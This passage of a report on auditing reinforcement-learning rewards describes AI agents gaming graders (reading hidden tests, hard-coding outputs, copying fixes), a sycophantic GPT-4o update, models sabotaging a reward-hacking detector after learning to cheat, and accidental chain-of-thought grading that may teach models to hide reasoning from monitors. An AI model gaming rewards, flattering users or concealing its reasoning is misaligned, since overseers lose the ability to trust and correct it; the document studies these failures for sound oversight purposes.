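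Publication is harder, because Apollo can't publish anything it learned from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the gap limits its conclusions. Under the Californian recommendations, state regulators would receive the unredacted findings. This works better for faults in a grader, because explaining one in public may require publishing the hidden tests.

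Someone also has to settle disputes over individual requests for access. Casper and colleagues want a process in which developers can object and a third party decides. If the developer decides, inspectors will have the most trouble seeing the graders that most need inspection.

### Too few people to read it all

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of the workload. METR and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The model doing the analysis came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

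Inspecting rewards would take longer still. If a model exploits a fault in 1 per cent of an environment's episodes, an inspector must read about 300 random episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the exploit at least once, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. At ten minutes per episode, this would take 50 hours for each environment. One person would need about six months to inspect the 21 environments that NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Super, and about 45 years to inspect DeepSeek's 1,800. The inspector would also have to recognise the exploit, which may require knowledge of software in one environment and of medicine in the next.

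Licensing will keep out unqualified auditors without increasing the number of qualified ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, which could at least make the work a more secure career. Evaluators could also share their methods and results so that a second team doesn't have to start from scratch. AI tools can sort episodes and flag suspicious ones, provided that people check the flagged episodes and a random sample of the rest.

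## Inspecting rewards and training environments for faults

An inspector with access to the training set-up has to do more than read the code to find faults. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a technical report on training teams of AI agents, describes how one developer audited its training environments before a run and then audited all 147 again every one to three days during training. The developer made 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments. It found many kinds of fault only because the model had begun to exploit them.

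A sensible procedure therefore starts with cheap checks on paper and ends with the behaviour of the model in training:

1. List every source of reward.
2. Record what each grader sees.
3. Look for ways to score without doing the task.
4. Run a small trial.
5. Compare the reward with an independent measure of what the developer wants.
6. Read a sample of high-scoring episodes.
7. Repeat as training proceeds.

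### What to check before anything runs

The list should include everything that affects a score. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi describes rewarding some coding attempts with

$$R = R_{\text{test}} \times S_{\text{solution}} \times S_{\text{behaviour}}.$$

Xiaomi's reward for its coding agent has five parts. The test score, $R_{\text{test}}$, is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. A grader model scores the quality of the code and how the agent went about the work. Xiaomi also reduces the reward for unusually long successes and penalises malformed tool calls. An inspector who recorded only "passes the tests" would have missed the other four parts.

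A time limit can act as a reward for speed. The *Avalon-M1* developers gave no points for speed, but they stopped each attempt at a time limit, which rose from two hours to about five during the run. In a typical training step, 35 to 50 per cent of attempts reached the limit. A team of agents that gets more done per hour earns more reward before the limit, so training favours teams that divide up the work.

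For each grader, the inspector records what the grader can see and what the model can see or change. Sometimes the grader sees too little, as when the robotic hand fooled human raters, but more often the model sees too much. In *Avalon-M1*, 60 environments gave the model some form of the reference answer, mostly through feedback, error messages or hidden data attached to a tool's output. One set of coding tasks responded to every failed submission by listing the hidden tests by name. The agents could also rewrite almost any file on the isolated computer where they worked, including files that the grader relied on. The developers decided to trust nothing on that computer and moved the reference answers to a separate server. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar precaution, grading submitted code in a separate environment.

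The search for loopholes should start with answers that take no skill, such as an empty file, the same answer every time or a random guess. In one *Avalon-M1* environment, agents had to build an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Printing "error" for every test case gave a score 75 per cent as high as the best honest attempt's, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that score.

A scoring formula can hide this kind of fault. Another environment tested whether a program could tell valid cryptographic inputs from invalid ones. Let $a$ be the share of valid inputs it accepts and $b$ the share of invalid inputs it rejects. The grader paid $a \times b$, which gives nothing to a program that accepts everything, since $1 \times 0 = 0$. But a program that flips a coin gets $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. In a simulation, the coin-flipper scored about eight times as much as the developers'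 own partly finished implementation. A better formula is

$$J = a + b - 1,$$

which pays zero for the constant answer and, on average, zero for the coin, and still pays 1 for perfect work.

The inspector should also check whether the environment contains finished solutions. In about a fifth of one set of 2,698 coding tasks, the code that the agent was supposed to write was already on another branch of the project. Agents can also get another program to do the work. One agent that had to write a database server in the programming language Rust wrote a Rust program that started a server written in Python.

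The most elaborate exploit in *Avalon-M1* occurred in a task to build a compiler, which translates source code into instructions that a computer can run. An agent ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the results in a table. The developers had anticipated this, so the grader renamed variables and changed the spacing before testing, but the agent's table ignored both. The agent scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt.

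### Running a small trial

People are slow at finding exploits like these, so developers now use models as attackers. Xiaomi had a "hack agent" probe its environments for leaks and weaknesses, closed the routes it found, and repeated the process until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. The agent found many routes that Xiaomi had never seen during training. Such testing can be cheap. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model attack 49 coding tasks three times each, for $10.18 in model fees.

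Honest attempts can also reveal faults. Xiaomi has a coding agent try each task four times before training. An auditing model works out what a correct solution requires, judges the four attempts against that, and compares its verdicts with the rewards. If an attempt passed but the auditor judges it wrong, the tests probably miss something. If an attempt failed but the auditor judges it right, the tests may be too strict or the environment may have broken.

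An inspector who looks only for cheating will overlook graders that reject good work. Rajan notes that OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used software-repair benchmark, and found that the graders for at least 59.4 per cent of them rejected correct solutions. When a grader wrongly gives a correct solution a score of zero during training, the model learns to avoid something it did well.

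A short training run can then show whether an exploit would spread. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong at the start but correct at the end, so copying it earned full reward. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the grader would reject. When they then applied reinforcement learning, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell.

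An inspector could use the design by teaching a small model both an honest method and a suspected exploit, then checking which one the reward strengthens. If it strengthens the honest method, that is weaker evidence than the opposite result, because a larger model may find exploits that nobody thought to include.

### When a rising reward stops meaning a better model

The reward should be compared with a measure that training doesn't optimize. This could be a second set of tests, a specialist's opinion of a few dozen answers, or whether a customer's software still works a month later. In the worked example of a Reward Report, only the hidden tests exposed the coding agent's problem.

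Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a reward model's score diverges from the true reward during optimisation. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against each of those, and scored the results with the large one. The smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's score rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

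They tracked how far training had moved the model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to an answer $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the trained model's probability. The average is over the trained model's own answers. If those answers are typically 100 times as likely as they were at the start, the divergence is about $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

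$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where a reward of zero is the starting model's average. The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how quickly faults in the reward model eat into them.

Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, which are invented values. The true reward peaks where its slope is zero:

$$\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} = e^{2.33} \approx 10.3.$$

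At that point the divergence is about 106, which for a 300-token answer means each token is about 1.4 times as likely as before. Gao and colleagues found that the measured reward eventually grew roughly in line with $d$, so the table below sets the measured reward equal to $d$.

| Distance $d$ | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
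| 20 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 30.0 | −0.6 |

At $d = 30$, the model is worse than it was before reinforcement learning, even though its measured reward is the highest of the run.

The formula has several caveats. The "true" reward in the experiment was itself a model's score. The fit probably fails very close to the starting point, and the same $d$ can mean different amounts of optimisation under different training methods. Gao and colleagues also found that a larger language model exploited the reward model about as much as a smaller one, whereas NVIDIA reports more exploitation by its more capable models. The curve's general shape has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026)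 points out that it is less clear how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the usual penalty for straying from the starting model worked like stopping training early. The true reward at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on the settings used. An inspector shouldn't accept such a penalty as proof that a reward is sound.

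An inspector can't determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from a grader's code, so they have to plot the curve. The chart should have $d$ or the training step on the horizontal axis and two lines, the measured reward and the independent measure, both taken on the same fixed set of tasks at each checkpoint. If the gap between them widens, someone should read the episodes. If the independent measure falls while the measured reward rises, the developer should stop using that reward and go back to an earlier checkpoint. Each environment needs its own chart, because an average over 147 environments can hide a severe failure in one.

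The independent line also needs enough data. If the pass rate falls from 60 to 55 per cent with 200 separate attempts at each checkpoint, the fall is about one standard error and could easily be chance. With 2,000 attempts at each checkpoint, the same fall is about three standard errors.

### Reading the episodes that score best

A random sample wastes much of an inspector's time. Suppose again that the model cheats in 1 per cent of episodes, and that every cheat is among the top-scoring 5 per cent. A fifth of the episodes in that top group are then cheats, so an inspector who samples 14 of them has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one cheat, because $0.8^{14} \approx 0.04$. Sampling from the whole run would take 300 episodes to give the same chance. If the grader gives only a pass or a fail, there is no top group, but the inspector can start with tasks on which the pass rate suddenly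 jumped.

Some exploits earn only middling scores, like the interpreter that printed "error", so a small random sample is still worth reading. The *Avalon-M1* developers also looked for large clusters of attempts with identical scores. For the three best attempts in each environment, they rebuilt the submitted work from the agent's edits and checked what it did.

Auditing only some of the work that a grader accepts may be enough to correct training. In the digit experiment, the researchers also audited accepted answers and adjusted the training accordingly. The model reached 97.2 per cent correct when they audited all of them, and 95.2 per cent when they audited a quarter. This was a single, simple task on which right answers were easy to tell from wrong ones.

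Models can do some of the inspection. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for cheating during the OpenAI run in which two exploits spread to nearly all the environments. It caught 95 per cent of the instances of these exploits when it could read the model's written reasoning and 60 per cent when it could see only actions and outputs. This is encouraging because GPT-4o was weaker than the model it was monitoring. But the exploits were simple enough to find afterwards with a text search, and nobody knows how many subtler ones GPT-4o missed.

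An inspector should run the code whenever doing so can settle the question. Rajan asked a model whether newly written tests would block a known exploit, then ran the tests to check. Even after he discarded tests that rejected the correct solution, 16 of the model's 42 claims that a test blocked the exploit were wrong.

### Repairing a fault and looking again

After developers close one loophole in a training environment, agents may exploit another. The *Avalon-M1* developers removed later versions of the code from the project histories in one set of tasks to stop agents from copying the official fix. In a later audit, agents downloaded the fix from the internet in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, and the rest scored 0.05.

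Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing on a smaller scale in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They blocked one route to a protected solution and replayed the recorded exploit, which failed. But a readable copy of the withheld test was still elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. Because replaying an old exploit tests only the old route, the inspector should also run fresh attempts after a repair and confirm that an honest solution still passes. The last check matters because 61.9 per cent of the repair tests that a model wrote for Rajan rejected the correct solution.

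Several developers also stop confirmed cheating from influencing training. Xiaomi and the developers of Beam set the reward for those attempts to zero, and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes removing them from the training data. This limits the damage, but developers still need to fix the environment because the detector may miss the next exploit.

### What the procedure would have caught in GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

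OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the GPT-4o update as a combination of changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The post doesn't give the weight of each reward signal. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

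The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

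The first three steps of the procedure would probably have exposed the risk before any training. A list of rewards would have included the ratings and their weight. The entry for what this grader sees would have read something like "one click, from a user who may be mistaken or upset". The obvious way to get a good rating from such a user without helping them is to agree with them, and OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

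A trial would have had to test the changes together, because OpenAI says that each had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and a flattering one scores 0.6. Two new signals, each with a weight of 0.3, both give the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering reply 0.9. With either signal alone, honesty wins:

$$0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.95 \quad\text{against}\quad 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.87.$$

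With both, the honest reply scores 1.10 and the flattering one 1.14. Neither separate trial would have given any warning.

The A/B test wasn't an independent measure because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to collect approval would therefore do well on it. A better measure would have been to ask the model factual questions, have the user insist on a wrong answer, and count how often the model gave in. Reading the replies that scored highest on the new signal would also have helped.

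This is easier to say in hindsight. Using the procedure, OpenAI would have known what to look for, but not how much flattery was too much. Still, its own testers had warned it. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

### When cheating on tests leads to worse behaviour

The thumbs-up signal could reward flattery directly. A faulty reward can also change behaviour that it never scored. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model some ways to cheat on coding tests, either through extra training documents or through its prompt. One way was to end the test program early with the code that signals success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning in real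 Anthropic coding environments where they knew these methods would work.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to behave badly on unrelated tests. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about hiding its real aims. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Betley and colleagues produced a similar effect by fine-tuning on insecure code, but here it came from rewards in the kind of environment developers use.

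Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An inspector who tested it only with questions would have missed the problem.

The researchers found three remedies: preventing the model from cheating, safety training on a wider variety of situations, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, which they call inoculation prompting. This one-line change to the prompt reduced the later misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model cheated in more than 99 per cent of attempts. The likely reason is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with breaking rules. An inspector should therefore read the training prompts alongside the graders, since the same exploit can have very different effects depending on the prompt.

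The results show that ordinary-looking coding rewards can produce this damage. They can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because the researchers picked vulnerable environments and told the model how to exploit them.

### How often models cheat

Luo and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, have some of the most recent figures. They studied attempts that had passed SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair. They counted a violation only if the record showed how the agent had cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating affected the grade or was meant to. They compared the models from each company on tasks that they had passed:

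| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Neither the rise nor the fall cleanly measures the models' honesty. The researchers used records from earlier test runs and didn't make sure every model had the same access to the internet or to the projects' history. They say differences in access might have contributed to the fall. A model that stops cheating may also fail the task, which removes it from the count, but this explains only about 7 points of the fall for Fable 5.1. Zero violations in 96 tasks is also compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent, since $0.97^{96} \approx 0.05$.

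Rates were much lower in other tests. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which covered older models, they ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Xiaomi says confirmed cheating stayed below 2 per cent of attempts throughout its training of MiMo-V2.6. But each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so a rate just under 2 per cent would mean nearly 500 cheating attempts per step, plus any that the detector missed.

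Researchers have also measured how many tasks allow cheating. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that when three leading models were asked to cheat, they found exploits in 22 per cent of 1,860 tasks. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a popular test of command-line agents, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks. These rates measure how many tasks can be exploited, and models might not use the exploits unless asked to cheat.

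The figure most relevant to an inspector comes from Rajan's study of successful attempts that other researchers had used to train a coding agent. He selected 873 attempts whose code differed from the official fix and had models review those that behaved differently on a case described in the task. The models judged 6.9 per cent of the 873 to be wrong fixes that the tests had accepted. One of these detected the random numbers used in the tests and returned answers from a table. Another removed security checks from a login system. No person labelled the cases, and a second model's review produced a somewhat higher rate.

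### What an inspection can miss

The result of an inspection depends on how capable the attacker is, so an inspection report should name the attacker. Rajan found that 22.4 per cent of his 49 coding tasks accepted code that behaved differently from the official fix when Claude Sonnet 4 was the attacker, and 57.8 per cent did when the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 was given the same tasks and instructions. An inspector who had used only the older model would have passed many faulty tasks. When a developer trains its most capable model yet, an equally capable attacker may not exist until that model is partly trained, so the developer should repeat the search with each new checkpoint.

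Weaker models can still help. Rajan cites *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, which found that repeated rounds of attack and repair cut Claude Opus 5's success rate at exploiting Terminal-Bench from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent, a large improvement, though about one attack in eight still succeeded.

Repairs may also push the model towards cheating that is harder to detect, if staff patch only what their monitor finds. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility and say they have seen no evidence of it so far, though such exploits would leave little evidence. An independent measure offers some protection because it can reveal a gap even when nobody can find the exploit behind it.

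An agent can learn the wrong objective even from a sound reward, as happened in CoinRun. The measured reward matched what the designers wanted throughout training, so a plot of the two would have shown no gap. An inspector might have caught the problem by listing what always accompanied success, noticing that the coin was always at the far right, and moving it. The same check is useful in any environment, for instance to see whether the correct answer is always the longest or the user is always right. But nobody can list every such coincidence, and the tasks used to train a language model contain far more of them than a platform game does.

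## Checking that a rule on reward design was kept

Proving that a reward is sound is hard, but proving that a developer followed a definite rule about how to build one should be easier. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both try to follow a rule that graders in reinforcement learning should not score a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. Both companies have broken this rule by accident, and enough is public about the breaches to show what checking it involves.

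Suppose a coding agent writes "I can't fix this, so I'll change the test" and does so. A grader that sees only the test results may pass the work, while one that also reads the reasoning will probably fail it. Under the second grader, the agent can earn more reward either by no longer changing tests or by no longer mentioning it in its reasoning. When OpenAI applied strong training pressure to the reasoning in the experiments mentioned earlier, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

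Developers would then lose a useful source of evidence, since OpenAI's monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it couldn't. In later work on whether models can control their reasoning, OpenAI describes this monitoring as one layer of defence alongside safety training, behavioural tests and code review. OpenAI finds the reasoning generally easy to monitor today but warns that this may not last.

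### Two errors at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that a technical error had let the model's reasoning affect its reward in fewer than 0.01 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes, although the company had tried to avoid any direct influence on that reasoning. These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. The breach was small, but it involved a subject on which an overseer would particularly want the model to reason openly.

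Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed a much larger error. In about 8 per cent of that model's RL episodes, the reward code had access to the chain of thought. The error occurred in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic doesn't give a separate share for those two models. Anyone who relied on the February document would therefore have believed that graders had access to Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than one episode in 10,000, although this second error had exposed more of it.

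Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the larger error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. The effect depends largely on the grader. A program that checks the total in a spreadsheet gives the same score whatever reasoning the model wrote beforehand. But in some cases reward models received the reasoning, and they could easily give a lower score to an admission of cheating.

The tests that Anthropic reports are inconclusive. When researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase, the model did just as well on mathematics problems, so it probably wasn't hiding a code in its choice of words there. But a paraphrase can't reveal what a model has learned to leave out. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must carry out a secret side task without alerting a monitor, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 per cent of attempts with long reasoning, compared with roughly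 zero for earlier models. The grading error may have contributed to the increase, but Mythos Preview is also much more capable than those models.

Opus 4.6 had shown a similar change, mentioning the side task in its reasoning 26 per cent of the time on the same test, down from 74 per cent for its predecessor. In February Anthropic suggested that the model's early training on older models' reasoning might partly explain such omissions. The larger grading error was another possible cause, but readers of the system card could not have known about it.

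*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical account by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, counts the larger error as at least the second independent incident of its kind. It also mentions an older model, Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning was exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. An inspector couldn't have called that a breach, because the company had no settled rule.

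Redwood guesses that many teams at Anthropic were building environments, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours of staff time, and that a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks. Reading exactly what the graders received in 100 random episodes would almost certainly have exposed the larger error, which affected 8 per cent of episodes, but would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of catching the smaller one.

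Redwood, an outsider, calls these guesses wild speculation. It adds that Anthropic relies little on readable reasoning in its risk assessments, so the incidents may not be typical of its safety work. In the same article, Redwood praises OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning away from graders. OpenAI later disclosed that it had also let graders see its models' reasoning.

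### How OpenAI found its breach and defended its models

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when graders can see a model's reasoning. It ran the system on past training runs and found that some graders, which were themselves language models, had read the reasoning of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5 per cent of episodes.

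The discovery came too late to affect the release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, and the breach became public more than a month later. OpenAI showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood Research, which responded with *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI revised the analysis to address Redwood's most important criticisms and added information the reviewer had needed.

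OpenAI argued that the breach had probably done little harm, citing two main pieces of evidence. First, it compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured effect on the rewards. Second, it tracked a monitorability score, which measures how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, and found that it stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the score unaffected.

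Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed. He wrote that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. For example, if news of the breach had raised his estimate of some danger from 1 to 2 per cent, the evidence would have brought it down to 1.2 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is one expert's judgement, and nobody could calculate it from the data.

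The remaining concern is that the training may have taught the models to suppress rare mentions of misaligned goals, such as a wish for power, or of other worrying things. The reviewer put the chance of this at perhaps 3 per cent. If it happened, developers might have missed evidence of a problem, and later models trained partly on these models' outputs might have inherited the habit. He thought a model's reasoning would probably still reveal any attempt to do something damaging, so developers would mainly lose evidence about the model's goals.

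Neither of OpenAI's main lines of evidence rules this out. To judge whether the reasoning influenced a grader, OpenAI measured how much graders disagree anyway, using versions that couldn't see the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. Redwood suggests that those versions might disagree with each other 3 per cent of the time, in which case the comparison couldn't exclude an extra 1 per cent of disagreement caused by the reasoning. The monitorability score could also stay level if the model stopped mentioning one rare subject and otherwise reasoned as before.

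### Fifteen episodes in a million

Redwood's reviewer tested the argument with a hypothetical case. Suppose the model mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1 per cent of the episodes that the affected grader scores, and that the grader lowers the reward only in those. The share of all episodes in which the reasoning changes the reward is

$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 1.5 \times 10^{-5},$$

or 15 in a million. The review prints $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, which is ten times too high for this case. The printed figure is correct for the 1 per cent of disagreement that OpenAI's comparison couldn't exclude, and the reviewer uses that percentage in a footnote.

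A rate of fifteen in a million could still matter, depending on how many episodes OpenAI ran. That number is secret, so the table uses three hypothetical episode counts.

| Episodes in the run | Scored by the affected grader | Reward changed, at 0.1% | Reward changed, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 15,000 | 15 | 150 |
| 100 million | 1.5 million | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 1 billion | 15 million | 15,000 | 150,000 |

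Fifteen episodes are very unlikely to teach a large model to conceal anything, but 15,000 might. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour broadly by fine-tuning it on only 6,000 examples. Their fine-tuning data contained nothing else, however, whereas the relevant episodes here would be scattered among a billion others.

Redwood speculates that the run might have used ten trillion tokens, which would match the bottom row if an episode averaged 10,000 tokens. It also isn't clear whether the 1.5 per cent refers to all of the model's reinforcement learning or only part of it, and Redwood cautiously assumes all of it.

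Reasoning that has only a weak influence on reward could also matter if it has that influence in every episode. Redwood assumes that such influences add up in proportion to their size. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the usual variation in reward, a billion episodes would change the reasoning about as much as 100,000 episodes in which it decided the whole reward. This is what one would expect from the simplest form of reinforcement learning if each update were small. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this assumption but thinks the leading laboratories probably know much more.

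OpenAI could use the secret number without publishing it. It ran several experiments in which graders put pressure on the reasoning, and the pressure didn't change the properties OpenAI measured. In all but one experiment, the pressure affected more samples than in any of the released models. Redwood found this evidence compelling for the properties tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a model might learn to drop a rare admission much faster or more slowly than it learns to sound confident, and Redwood would like OpenAI to test that directly.

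The verdict also depends on how far the reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer finds the analysis very reasonable if the company's unexplained statements are probably true, but "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes that the company would select evidence in its own favour. Even a regulator that doesn't assume bad faith shouldn't have to rely on goodwill, so it needs to see the number of episodes.

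### Why keeping the rule may not be enough

Redwood thinks other influences on the reasoning text may well matter more than these accidents. One is fine-tuning on the outputs of earlier models, which OpenAI sometimes does. A new model can then copy reasoning habits that an old grader produced. Anthropic does this too, and its series of models trained on earlier outputs goes back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A company could therefore follow the rule in its current training run and still pass on the effects of an older run.

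Training can also influence a model's reasoning through spillover. A model rewarded for careful, inoffensive answers may start to write careful, inoffensive reasoning too, even though no grader sees that reasoning. The effect is probably stronger if the model doesn't clearly separate its reasoning from its answers. Anthropic reports that its recent models occasionally write something like private reasoning in the answer meant for the user, which graders are supposed to read.

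Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's do. He attributes this largely to pressure from Anthropic's training, and thinks the main cause was indirect pressure of this sort rather than the accidents. If he is right, a regulator who fined Anthropic for the 8 per cent and checked nothing else would have missed the larger cause.

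Redwood concludes that activists and company staff shouldn't focus too much on this one rule. That seems right as a warning against treating compliance as proof of honest reasoning. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model reports its reasoning completely and accurately. But the rule takes little effort to follow, and a developer that can't keep it is unlikely to keep a more complicated one, so it is still a good test of whether a company controls its own training.

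### Writing the rule so that a program can check it

A regulator could write this policy into law in several ways, and the wording would determine what evidence an inspector needed.

| Wording | What a program can do | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No grader may receive the reasoning | Search everything sent to graders for the reasoning text | A summary of the reasoning, or thinking written in the answer |
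| No reward may depend on the reasoning | Change the reasoning, leave the rest alone and score the episode again | An influence smaller than the grader's ordinary variation |
| Nobody may select training examples by their reasoning | Check what the filters for fine-tuning data can read | Habits already present in the examples |
| Training must not make the reasoning less informative | Compare monitorability scores across checkpoints | Rare omissions that the score doesn't test |

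The first wording is the easiest to enforce. A developer can place a random string of letters in the reasoning of some test episodes and search the graders' inputs for it. If the string turns up, the grader had access to the reasoning, and no one has to establish whether that access affected the grades.

Redwood proposes the test in the second row. It works well when the grader is an ordinary program, because the score should stay exactly the same. It is harder with a language model, whose score may vary each time it reads the same episode. Suppose the score varies with a standard deviation of one point, and that seeing the reasoning costs the model one point in 1 per cent of episodes. The average loss is 0.01 points. A developer that scored each episode once with the original reasoning and once with a replacement would need about

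$$\left(\frac{3 \times \sqrt{2}}{0.01}\right)^2 = 180{,}000$$

episodes for that loss to reach three standard errors. A large laboratory could do this, but a visiting inspector probably couldn't. The test is still worth running on a smaller scale, because it can catch a summary that the text search misses.

The third wording would change what Anthropic is now allowed to do. Anthropic lists filters that can read the reasoning as an exception to its policy, because it used them on some transcripts from older models in its fine-tuning data. Such filters may have good uses, such as removing garbled text. A law would have to say whether they are allowed, or companies would decide for themselves.

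Developers also have to report what a scan failed to check. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes a different automated scan, which looked for environments that might reward models for seeking power. The scan failed to run on 4 per cent of Opus 4.6's environments. Anthropic had people review those environments, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty. Without that review, a fault the size of OpenAI's could have gone undetected if it lay entirely within the unscanned 4 per cent.

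### Keeping logs, sharing the scale and scanning before release

OpenAI could examine its past runs only because enough information about them had survived. A regulator should require developers to keep the exact input to each grader, the score it returned, the version of the grader's code and the point in training when it was used. Text is easy to store. At about four bytes per token, Redwood's guess of ten trillion tokens comes to 40 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives. Screenshots from computer-use tasks would need much more space, so a developer might keep only a random sample of them.

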